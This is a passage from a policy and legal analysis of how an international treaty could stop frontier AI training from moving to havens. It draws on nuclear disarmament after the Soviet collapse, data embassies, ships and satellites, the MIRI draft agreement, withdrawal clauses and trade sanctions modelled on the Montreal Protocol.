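Kazakhstan received extensive American funding and technical help. Ukraine bargained harder, because many of its officials saw Russia as a threat. In 1993 it claimed ownership of the warheads, citing the value of the plutonium and uranium inside them. That November its parliament agreed to dismantle only 42 per cent of the warheads, and only in return for foreign aid and a promise that Russia and the United States would never use nuclear weapons against it. Ukraine's position was stronger because Russia's parliament had refused to complete START until all three countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so any one of them could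 block an agreement that both large powers wanted.

In January 1994, the presidents of Russia, the United States and Ukraine agreed on an exchange. Russia would turn some of the uranium from the warheads into reactor fuel for Ukraine, the United States would help pay for dismantling, and Ukrainians could watch the work. Ukraine's parliament ratified START three weeks later. Ukraine completed its accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in December, on the day it received its security assurances.

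Those assurances are in the Budapest Memorandum, which Russia, Britain and the United States signed with each of the three countries. The three powers promised to respect each country's borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion, and to seek help from the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened the country with nuclear weapons. They did not promise to defend it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and as a permanent member of the Security Council it could veto any response by the council.

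Governments will remember Ukraine's experience when great powers offer them something for turning away AI developers. Ukraine received the fuel and money, but twenty years later Russia, its stronger neighbour, broke its promise of restraint. The bargain may still have been right for Ukraine, which couldn't launch the warheads and would have faced isolation if it had kept them. But the breach suggests that a country that could host AI developers should ask for benefits that arrive every year while it keeps its word. Such an exchange suits AI better than warheads, because the host can accept data centres again if the payments stop, whereas Ukraine could not get its weapons back.

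Belarus later exposed a gap in the promise. Its Foreign Ministry, in *Nuclear Disarmament, WMD Non-proliferation and Export Control*, describes the country as the first to voluntarily renounce the nuclear weapons it could have inherited. In 2022 Belarus removed the aim of being nuclear-free from its constitution, and since 2023 it and Russia have said that Russian nuclear weapons are on its territory. Both maintain that this is lawful because Russia controls the weapons. A government that had promised only not to train prohibited models could likewise argue that it was lawful to host a foreign company's data centre because the company controlled it.

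Five other former Soviet republics have closed that gap by treaty. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan signed it in September 2006, about fifteen years after independence, at Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union had exploded more than 450 nuclear devices. The treaty bans both their own and foreign nuclear weapons from their territory. It took effect in 2009 and requires members to accept the IAEA's stricter form of inspection.

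None of the five Central Asian states had a nuclear weapons programme to give up when they first jointly called for a nuclear-weapon-free zone, yet they took nine years to sign the treaty. The hardest question was how to treat an older defence pact between Russia and some of them. The new treaty leaves earlier agreements in force, and the United States, Britain and France feared that Russia could use the pact to bring its nuclear weapons back. All five nuclear powers signed a protocol in 2014 promising not to use nuclear weapons against the members, but the US Senate has not approved it. Negotiators of an AI treaty could face a similar dispute over a host country's existing contracts with a foreign cloud company or government.

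### Conditions on recognition, membership and aid

Other governments have most influence over a new state in its first months, when it wants recognition, money and seats in international organisations. The European Community used this influence in December 1991, when it adopted *Guidelines on the Recognition of New States in Eastern Europe* (1991). The British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the guidelines listed acceptance of all relevant disarmament and non-proliferation commitments as a factor in recognition (Hansard, 1992). In a further statement, the Community asked the Soviet republics for assurances that they would carry out Soviet treaties and keep the nuclear weapons under single control (CVCE, 1997).

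The Community's members did not apply the conditions evenly. Germany recognised Croatia before the Community's arbitration commission had reported on it. Macedonia satisfied the commission but had to wait for recognition because Greece objected to its name. France joined in demanding non-proliferation commitments from others but did not enter the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself until August 1992. Governments also very rarely withdraw recognition, so they can use it as leverage only once.

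Members of the United Nations could not properly require an applicant to sign an AI treaty, because the International Court of Justice advised in 1948 that they may not make their votes on admission depend on conditions that the UN Charter does not contain. Regional organisations have more freedom to set conditions. In the 1990s the Council of Europe required new members to promise to abolish the death penalty. Ukraine joined in 1995, went on executing prisoners for more than a year, and abolished the penalty in 2000, after the organisation had threatened to suspend its delegation. Russia joined in 1996 and stopped executions, but never ratified the ban.

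Aid gives donors influence for longer, because they can stop paying. The US Congress paid to dismantle Soviet weapons only in states committed to obeying arms-control agreements. The work took years, so recipients had a continuing reason to cooperate.

A new state can also bind itself legally by a declaration, but the commitment may last only as long as powerful states want it to. When Kosovo declared independence in 2008, it accepted an international plan that limited its security force to 2,500 lightly armed members. It called this commitment irrevocable and invited all states to rely on it. In December 2018 its parliament voted to turn the force into an army. Serbia protested, but the United States, Kosovo's main protector, supported the change.

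Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. Economic and political pressure on a new state does not make a treaty void, although the conference that adopted the convention condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. But a legally valid promise can still seem illegitimate to the state that was pressured into making it, and cause resentment there. In 1901 the United States made Cuba write an American right of intervention into its constitution as a condition of ending a military occupation, and gave up that right in 1934 after decades of Cuban opposition. If the states that recognise an independent Greenland demand a ban on AI hosting that they have not accepted themselves, a later Greenlandic government will have a good argument for dropping it.

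### Special zones and territories outside a government's control

A special economic zone is still part of the country that created it. Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds each party for its whole territory unless the parties intended otherwise, and under Article 27 a party can't use its domestic law to excuse a breach.

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is a strong test of those rules. Its American-backed founders set it up under a 2013 law that let certain zones write their own commercial rules, charge low taxes and run their own courts. Companies there can choose to follow another country's regulations. Honduras kept control of foreign relations and criminal law, so a Honduran promise not to host prohibited AI development would apply in Próspera too.

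Keeping the promise could be expensive. The Honduran Congress repealed the law on the zones in 2022, and Próspera's owners brought an arbitration claim for nearly $11 billion, about a third of the country's annual GDP. The Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional in September 2024. Próspera kept operating, relying on a guarantee of 50 years of legal stability, and the arbitration was still under way in 2025. Nasry Asfura, whose party had created the zones, became president in January 2026, so the zone may survive. If a country joined an AI treaty before it granted such a guarantee, investors would find it hard to claim that the ban had surprised them.

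Autonomous territories can be a more serious gap, because governments sometimes leave them out of treaties on purpose. Denmark joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without Greenland, whose parliament agreed to take part only in 2023. Britain decides treaty by treaty whether to include territories such as Bermuda and the Cayman Islands. Unless an AI treaty rules out such exclusions, a party could comply at home while one of its territories hosted prohibited AI development.

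A government can also sign an agreement in good faith but be unable to enforce it in territory it doesn't control. Cheap hydropower attracted so many Bitcoin miners to Abkhazia, which most states regard as part of Georgia, that the region suffered power cuts and tried to ban mining. Transnistria, a breakaway part of Moldova, legalised mining in 2018 and ran its power station on free Russian gas until January 2025. Neither Georgia nor Moldova could send inspectors to these territories. The European Court of Human Rights has held Russia responsible for abuses in Transnistria because Russia has decisive influence over the authorities there. An AI treaty could assign responsibility in the same way, but only if the controlling state had joined.

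### Data embassies and Saudi Arabia's proposed hubs

A data embassy is a foreign government's computer room that the host country has agreed not to enter without that government's permission. Estonia signed the first such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 so that copies of its land register and other records would survive an invasion or cyberattack. Monaco later made a similar agreement with Luxembourg. The rooms remain part of Luxembourg's territory.

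In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would extend the idea to commercial computing. A foreign government could run its own data centre in the kingdom under its own law, with immunities like those of an embassy. A company could also run one under a foreign government's law if that government had an agreement with Saudi Arabia. Finally, a provider in the kingdom could store its customers' data under a foreign country's law, and Saudi courts would help enforce that country's orders. The law was still a draft at the end of 2025.

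If Saudi Arabia joined an AI treaty, it would be obliged to the other parties to keep prohibited training out of these buildings, because the buildings would still be on its soil. It might also have promised a guest government that no inspector would enter. Neither promise would cancel the other, so Saudi Arabia would have to break one of them. There would be no conflict if the guest had joined the same treaty and let inspectors in. If the guest had not joined, Saudi Arabia could cut off the electricity or refuse to admit more chips, though this might breach the hub agreement. A host that joined the treaty first could refuse to sign any hub agreement that lacked a right of inspection.

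### Sealand and ships at sea

Sealand is a wartime gun platform in the North Sea, about eleven kilometres off the English coast. Roy Bates, who ran a pirate radio station, occupied it in 1967 and declared it a principality. In 1968, an English court ruled that it could not try his son for firing at a passing vessel, because the platform was outside British waters, which then extended three nautical miles from the coast.

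In 2000, HavenCo began renting out server space on Sealand, promising customers freedom from most countries' laws. It attracted only a handful of clients, mainly gambling sites. Its internet connection was poor, its electricity came from generators, and its founders fell out with the Bates family. The business faded within a few years and closed in 2008. Its legal position was also weak, because no state recognises Sealand and Britain had extended its territorial waters to twelve nautical miles in 1987, which took in Sealand. A British treaty commitment would therefore apply there.

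A ship would be a more practical haven. The engines of a large cruise ship produce more than enough power for ten thousand H100s. Running the chips for a month would take roughly 2,200 tonnes of fuel, which a big ship can carry, and the crew could load the training data in port. In 2023, Del Complex, an art project presented as a company, announced barges in international waters with more than 10,000 H100s each. The serious plans are for ships moored in harbours, where the coastal state's law applies. Mitsui O.S.K. Lines, a Japanese shipping company, and its partner Kinetics aim to start operating a converted ship with up to 73 megawatts of capacity in 2027.

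A treaty duty that covered flagged ships would apply to a floating data centre on the high seas if the country where it was registered had joined. The countries with large open registries would need to join, and even then an owner could re-register the ship in a non-member country within days. Warships may board a vessel that has no nationality, but the law of the sea does not allow them to board a foreign ship just because someone is training an AI model on it.

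States have made an exception for a similar problem before, when pirate radio ships broadcast from outside their waters. In 1965, European governments agreed to punish their own citizens for supplying the ships or advertising on them. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea went further and let any country that could receive the broadcasts arrest those responsible, a rule that would be hard to apply to AI because training sends out no signal. The 1965 agreement would be a good model for dealing with floating data centres, which need fuel, spare parts and engineers, since most of these would come from states that could forbid the trade.

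### Data centres in orbit

Orbital computing exists, but only on a very small scale. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with a single H100 in November 2025 and used it to train a very small language model. Google plans to test two satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as data centres. Ten thousand H100s would need about 150 times the power that the International Space Station's original solar panels supply, so a prohibited training run in orbit is not an immediate danger.

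The law is clearer for satellites than for ships. The Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its private companies do in space, and requires the state to authorise and continually supervise them. The state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. An AI treaty could build on these duties. Few countries can launch anything heavy, so parties could also refuse to launch a satellite unless its owner had accepted the ban. A company could still buy a satellite after launch and control it from a country outside the treaty. The launching states would remain liable for damage if it crashed, but they might have no way to switch off its chips.

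## What a treaty against relocation would have to say

A treaty against relocation has to define the prohibited work, cover people who might do it abroad, and keep members from leaving when hosting that work becomes profitable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published one of the few drafts detailed enough to test clause by clause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with notes on each. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

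The book argues that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. Scher and colleagues start from that danger and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of it would be unacceptable, though they acknowledge that experts disagree about the risk. The draft is so strict about other countries because, on this premise, a single project anywhere could kill everyone, so stopping nine out of ten would not be enough. A government that expected serious but survivable damage might accept a narrower text with fewer limits on research.

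### Limits on training and chips

Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before starting a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a party must report it, hand over all the code and training data for the run, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. The earlier draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* let a party go ahead if the treaty's agency did not reply within 30 days. Under the newer text, a country with one modest national cluster would need American and Chinese approval for every run in the middle range.

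Developers had already passed the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP when MIRI chose it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Many of these are available for anyone to download, so no government can recall them. The draft therefore limits further training of models that predate the agreement to 10²³ FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposes a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP.

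Each party must register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, have a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a task. The first register is due 120 days after the agreement takes effect, with updates every 90 days. Parties must also give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before anyone moves AI chips, whether within a country or to another member state.

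Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume a less precise number format, in which each chip does about two and a half times the 10²¹ FLOP a month used earlier. At that rate, the 16 chips would pass the 10²³ limit for existing models in 73 days. A developer could copy a public model to an office in almost any country and retrain it beyond the limit without owning a cluster that required registration. The registration threshold is therefore much better at preventing new models than at controlling changes to existing ones.

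Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. A treaty can't bind non-parties, so parties must normally refuse to sell such chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside the agreement. Chips already in a non-party's data centres would stay there. A country that joined with no large clusters would have nothing to enter in the first register, and its main new task would be to monitor chip sales.

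### Duties that follow money and people

Article VIII bars parties from assisting, encouraging or sharing prohibited research. Its examples include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing the research, and supplying controlled tools or chips. Scher and colleagues explain the long list with the example of a company in one country employing someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each government would have to stop the part of the work under its authority, so none could argue that the real offence took place elsewhere.

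In a post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI says these duties "travel with people and organizations", but the draft is less clear. It requires each state to stop prohibited research by anyone "within its jurisdiction", which may or may not include a citizen working abroad. The ban on assistance mentions only research, so a bank that lent money for a huge foreign training run using well-known methods could argue that it had not financed research.

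The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is better on both points. Under Article I, a party may not help, encourage or induce anyone, in any way, to do anything that the convention prohibits. Article VII requires each party to make the prohibited acts crimes on its territory and to apply those laws to its citizens wherever they are. A party must also prevent the acts in any place under its control, which would include a breakaway region that it controls in another country. But the rule on conduct abroad covers only human beings, so an AI treaty would have to extend it to companies.

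Even a well-worded treaty depends on national laws. Twenty-five years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, only about 120 of its 193 parties had reported laws that covered all its basic requirements. Many of the others have little chemical industry and had seen no urgent reason to legislate. Countries without AI clusters might see no urgent reason either.

The treaty needs a separate clause that clearly bans buying computing time for prohibited development, wherever the chips are. Scher and colleagues would let customers from non-parties rent chips in party states, because inspectors would continuously monitor large clusters there, though parties could end this access if necessary. They include no separate rule for companies from party states that rent chips in non-parties. The ban would apply whether a company's engineers control the training run from home, where their government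 can prosecute them for what they do on its own territory, or go abroad too, in which case it has to prosecute them on the basis of their nationality.

There are few enough AI researchers for governments to know many of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps only hundreds of whom are critical to the most advanced models. Article IX suggests interviews by American and Chinese officials, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and checks on where people with relevant experience work. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would also have tracked these people's whereabouts, but the newer draft mentions only their employment.

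Neither draft forbids researchers to emigrate. MIRI writes in its post that governments should discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states, and that researchers who move abroad for prohibited work should know they risk arrest. It also proposes funding jobs in safer research, so that a haven would have to pay more to recruit them. The United States and other countries did something similar for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

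### Freedom of research and movement

Under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), everyone may leave any country, including their own. Governments can restrict this right by law when national security requires it. However, the committee that monitors the covenant has concluded that a government may not keep people in the country merely because they know state secrets. The Soviet Union refused exit visas to many Jewish scientists for that reason. A rule that stopped AI researchers from leaving because of what they know would be very similar.

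Governments can avoid most of this problem by punishing prohibited work instead of travel. A researcher could then live anywhere and would commit a crime only by joining a prohibited project. This is a weaker deterrent, because the home state can't arrest someone who never returns. States faced the same difficulty with aircraft hijackers and agreed in 1970 that any party that found a suspect on its territory must either extradite or prosecute. With a similar rule for AI, a researcher who had worked in a haven could safely visit only countries outside the treaty.

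The restrictions on research are harder to defend. A chemist can look up many controlled substances in the lists attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the MIRI draft an AI researcher would have to judge whether a new idea "would materially advance toward ASI" (superintelligence). Officials could also change the boundary with immediate effect for 30 days. People should be able to know in advance what is a crime, yet someone abroad could become an offender overnight. A ban on publication would also conflict with free speech in many countries. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the government could keep privately developed ideas secret.

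Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it here with evidence that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount each year. If that continued for four years, a run of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP could match what 10²⁴ achieves today, and 16 H100s could complete it in nine days. Almost any country could then host dangerous work on machines too small to require registration. A treaty that limits only compute would therefore become ineffective within a few years, so a lasting treaty seems to need some restriction on research.

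The restriction in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft covered any improvement to the methods behind leading models and research into entirely different kinds of AI. The newer version exempts specialised work such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling. Negotiators could narrow the restriction further with a published list of prohibited methods, penalties only for work done after a method is listed, and an exemption for general teaching.

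MIRI also admits that a government could abuse the power to track researchers, but argues that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power much more. That may be right if MIRI's view of AI is right, but it wouldn't protect a dissident scientist whose government used the treaty as an excuse to take away her passport. The treaty should state that it gives no government a new power to stop people from leaving.

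### What a government can do through its companies abroad

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) estimated how many foreign data centres a government might influence through the companies that run them. In 2024 they searched for projects in 193 countries, mainly with an AI search tool, and checked the sources by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects outside the United States, in 123 countries and worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects by number but 48 per cent by investment value, which they used as a rough measure of computing power. Among projects described as AI-related, American companies operated 27 per cent by number and 56 per cent by value. Chinese companies operated 5 per cent of all the projects by value.

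The American share could be higher, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the investment. American companies had about three-quarters of the rest. The American share could also be lower, because China publishes little about its data centres. The sample relies on public reports and includes projects that may never open.

About 54 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States, according to a market estimate that Richardson and colleagues cite. Adding 48 per cent of the rest gives the share over which the United States could claim authority:

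0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76.

The researchers get 80 per cent for AI data centres. The same method gives about 88 per cent with Epoch AI's figure of 72 per cent for the American share of AI compute, although this combines figures from different sources.

A legal claim doesn't always give a government control. Equinix, one of the American operators on the researchers' list, mostly rents space and power to customers who own their servers. It can cut off customers but may not know what their chips are computing. Host governments can also resist. In 1982 the United States ordered foreign subsidiaries of American companies not to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain told several companies to ignore the order, and a Dutch court held that an American-owned company registered in the Netherlands was Dutch. The United States withdrew the order within months.

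If the host had joined the same AI treaty, this conflict would largely disappear, because both governments would want the work to stop. If the host had not joined, nationality jurisdiction would not cover data centres with local operators, and an American operator could sell its site to a local buyer. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects with no known American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. A treaty could cover more of these sites by making parties responsible for foreign companies that their own companies control, and could limit such sales by forbidding the sale of a large cluster to anyone who has not accepted the ban. It would still need the host's consent to cover sites that were local from the start.

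### When the duties begin and how they change

Scher and colleagues give parties 120 days to register their chips after the agreement takes effect, but include no article specifying when it takes effect. Miotti includes such a clause, with a 60-day delay. Requiring many countries, or particular ones, to join first could cause a much longer delay. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications and took effect in 1997, four years after it opened for signature. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states and has never taken effect, because several of them have refused.

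In four years, a developer in the Emirates could build two data centres one after the other. Anyone who expects a ban has a reason to start early. States can shorten the wait by applying a treaty provisionally from the day they sign, which Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows. They could also announce that investors will get no compensation for prohibited development begun after the treaty opens for signature.

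The limits then have to fall as algorithms improve. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's first members are the United States and China, each with a veto. Together they could also amend the main text for every other party without asking them.

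In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, a 15-member council decides most questions by majority, but any party can block an amendment to the main text. Giving every party this veto would be fairer, but a single possible haven could then stop the treaty from improving. As a compromise, the Montreal Protocol on ozone lets its parties tighten limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change then binds all parties without new ratifications.

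### Leaving the agreement

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a much easier exit than MIRI does.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events that threaten a country's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
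| Duty before leaving | Remove or disable all large clusters | None proposed |

Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that, after being far behind, obtains enough chips to reach the training limit and starts building a data centre. The parties would want to leave the agreement soon enough to stay ahead. Because the fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. Most treaties require longer notice, and four months would be at the 28th percentile of a sample of 86. During the five years, a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax the limits, and the agreement would end if the parties could not accept its conditions or agree to an extension.

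Scher and colleagues at MIRI worry about what a state would keep after withdrawing. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and kept its nuclear facilities. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a departing state would have to give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment during its 12-month notice period, and it would still face action by the other parties if it then pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go further than the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties.

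Four months' notice is too short to protect against a haven, because a developer with chips and an empty factory could finish a data centre in that time. Even 12 months might not be enough if the departing state had no clusters, since it would have nothing to dismantle. The MIRI draft controls chips but not the construction of buildings or power lines, so a state could prepare a site during its year of notice and install the chips after leaving, if it could get them.

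An early member might later want to leave the treaty. In the earlier example, a country had a one-in-twenty chance of earning $5 billion from prohibited development, so an offer worth $300 million made joining worthwhile. If a developer later offers it $5 billion, the country can gain $4.7 billion by leaving, even after repaying the $300 million. A developer is more likely to make such an offer if the country's neighbours have kept their own promises.

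General treaty law would give that country little help in leaving the treaty. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a state can rely on a fundamental change of circumstances only if, among other conditions, the parties did not foresee the change. The parties to this treaty would have foreseen that hosting might become profitable, since that was why they made the treaty. A withdrawal clause is more useful to the country because each state decides for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger. A government could easily claim that refusing an offer worth a fifth of its national income would endanger them.

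If no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states normally cannot leave a treaty that has no such clause. When North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the United Nations replied that it could not do so unless every other party agreed. Omitting the clause would bind a reluctant host more firmly in law, but it might also discourage the host from joining, and a state that can't leave may break the rules instead. A better choice for possible hosts would be to allow withdrawal after a long notice period, with some duties continuing for years afterwards, as Article 70 permits.

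### Binding states through the Security Council

The UN Security Council could bind countries that refuse to join a treaty if it found a threat to peace under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It used this power in Resolution 1540, which it passed unanimously in April 2004, soon after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution forbids states from supporting non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires every state to outlaw such efforts and control the relevant materials and exports.

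A similar resolution could work well against AI havens, because most developers are companies, which are non-state actors. It would also bind a new country from the day it joined the United Nations, regardless of which treaties it had inherited. However, a state could still carry out the prohibited work itself unless the Council added a rule on governments' own projects.

Compliance with Resolution 1540 has been slow and uneven. Governments had six months to report on their laws. Two years after the vote, 62 of the UN's 191 members had not reported, most of them in Africa, the Caribbean and the South Pacific. By 2022 about 185 of 193 had reported at least once, but a country can report and still lack many of the required laws. The committee that reviews the reports can arrange help for such a country but can't punish it. Small states with few officials would probably be slow to carry out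 an AI resolution too.

Several governments accused the Council of acting as a world legislature. The Council usually responds to a particular crisis, but here its 15 members were imposing general and permanent duties on all other states. India warned that this could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, had similar doubts but voted in favour. Supporters replied that existing treaties did not deal adequately with terrorists and that a new one would take too long.

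Supporters of an AI resolution could make the same argument about speed, but it would persuade few developing countries if the permanent members exempted themselves. The United States or China could also veto the resolution, so the Security Council could extend an agreement between them to other countries but couldn't replace one.

### A model clause for a state without large clusters

The clause below is for a possible host that has no large clusters when it signs. It is based on the Chemical Weapons Convention's broad ban on assistance, which it extends to companies. The notice period is slightly longer than the 22 months it takes to build a large data centre in the Emirates. One megawatt can run about 650 H100s, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in roughly six weeks, so the host has to report a site of that size before construction starts. The last paragraph protects the host from having to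 keep a promise that the leading powers have abandoned.

1. The Party shall not carry out, host or permit prohibited development in any place under its authority or control. This includes autonomous territories, special zones, premises lent to foreign governments, and ships and satellites on its registers.
2. The Party shall not help anyone to carry out prohibited development in any country. It shall make it a crime for its citizens, residents and companies, and for foreign companies that they control, to fund or staff such work or to supply it with chips, electricity or computing time. This clause does not restrict general teaching or anyone's right to leave the country.
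3. The Party shall inform the treaty's secretariat before anyone starts to build a site that can supply more than one megawatt to computers. It shall register every cluster above the treaty's size limit before the cluster begins work, and shall admit the treaty's inspectors to both.
4. The Party shall make no agreement with a company or government that would prevent it from carrying out this clause. It shall pay no compensation for the loss of prohibited development that an investor began after the treaty opened for signature.
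5. A lower training threshold binds the Party six months after two-thirds of all parties approve it, if they include a majority of the parties without large clusters.
6. The Party may leave on 24 months' notice. For three years after leaving, it shall not allow prohibited development at any site that it approved, or under any contract that it made or permitted, while it was a member.
7. If the United States or China leaves the treaty or openly resumes prohibited development, the Party may suspend this clause on 90 days' notice.

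## Trade restrictions and payments that bring hold-outs in

A country can stay out of an agreement to stop a dangerous kind of AI development and still benefit from it. If dozens of other countries stop that development, the country outside becomes safer too, and it can also take the business they turn away. Treaties on fishing, pollution and the climate have a similar weakness, which governments have tried to overcome by restricting trade with countries that stay out and by paying countries that join.

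### Why most countries would rather stay outside

No court or police force can make a state join a treaty or remain in it. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, which is the starting point of Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. Suppose k countries have joined. Let M(k) be what each member then gains and O(k) what each outsider gains. The membership is stable if

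M(k) ≥ O(k − 1) and O(k) ≥ M(k + 1).

The first condition means that no member would do better by leaving, which would reduce the membership to k − 1. The second means that no outsider would do better by joining.

The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, applies these conditions to ten identical countries with a shared pollution problem. Without an agreement, each country gets 3,800 units of benefit. If all ten cooperated, each would get 20,000, but a country that left while the other nine kept cooperating would get 32,600. Countries keep leaving until only three remain. Each of the three gets 4,600, and each outsider gets 6,200. An outsider that joined as the fourth member would get only 5,600, so it stays out.

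Other assumptions produce larger or smaller groups. But Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that cooperation is often hardest when it would achieve most, because only heavy penalties would then deter free riders, and these usually hurt the countries that impose them. An AI agreement with three members out of ten would achieve even less than the pollution agreement. Pollution cuts by three countries make the air somewhat cleaner, but a developer refused by three countries could still do its training run in one of the other seven.

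### How a trade measure tips participation

Trade can change these incentives. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows this with five identical countries. A country that joins the agreement gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. A country that stays out keeps 5 for itself, so it is always 3 better off than if it had joined. Free trade between any two countries is worth 3 to each. In the version that links trade to membership, members and outsiders put tariffs on each other and lose the gains from free trade between them.

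| Other countries inside | Join, no trade link | Stay out, no trade link | Join, trade link | Stay out, trade link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 17 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 16 | 19 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 18 | 21 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 22 | 25 | 22 | 13 |

Without the link, staying out always pays. With it, a country should join once three others have. Joining gains it free trade with the k members but loses it free trade with the other outsiders, and it gives up the 3 it saved by staying out. If N is the number of countries, t the value of trade with one partner and g the saving from staying out, joining pays when

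tk > t(N − 1 − k) + g, or k > (N − 1)/2 + g/2t.

Here the result is 2.5, so three members are enough. If trade were worth only 1, a country would gain from joining only after all four others had joined. The linked game also has two stable outcomes. Either every country joins and gets 22, or every country stays out and gets 17 because none wants to join first and lose its trade.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this on students in Germany, in groups of five. When any one player could impose the link and trade was worth 3, 19 of 20 groups tried it and 15 succeeded in cooperating. When trade was worth 1, all 20 tried it and fewer than half succeeded. In another version, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it, and those who did were bound to cooperate. Nearly every group that adopted the link under this rule did well. A treaty can copy the rule by taking effect only after a minimum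 number of countries have ratified it. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) finds that a credible threat of sanctions combined with such a clause may bring every country in, and then no country has to restrict trade.

Real countries are not identical, and Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, find that differences between them can make an embargo ineffective or even counterproductive. AI hosting adds a further difficulty, because an outsider's expected income rises as others join. Take the earlier twenty candidates competing for $5 billion of business, and suppose that each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider $100 million. With k members, an outsider should join if

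$100 million × k > $5 billion ÷ (20 − k).

This holds when k is between 3 and 17. Once three countries have joined, others follow until membership stops at 18. Each of the remaining two has an even chance of gaining $5 billion, worth $2.5 billion on average, and would lose only $1.8 billion in trade by staying out. The last country would join only if each member's restrictions cost it more than $263 million. Most candidates for hosting are small markets that could hardly inflict such losses by themselves, so the treaty would need large importers such as the United States, China and the European Union.

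### The Montreal Protocol

The strongest real case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. A company could have escaped the limits by making CFCs in a country outside the treaty and shipping them back. Article 4 blocked this by requiring parties to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later to stop exporting the chemicals to them. It also provided for a ban on importing non-parties' products that contained the chemicals. Non-parties that could show they obeyed the limits were exempt.

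The parties considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. Experts judged this impractical, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), and the parties never adopted it. Barrett thinks governments believed the threat to ban trade because carrying it out would have benefited members by keeping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. The threat also helped make members comply. When Russia warned in the 1990s that it would miss its targets, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions, and Barrett reports that this worked.

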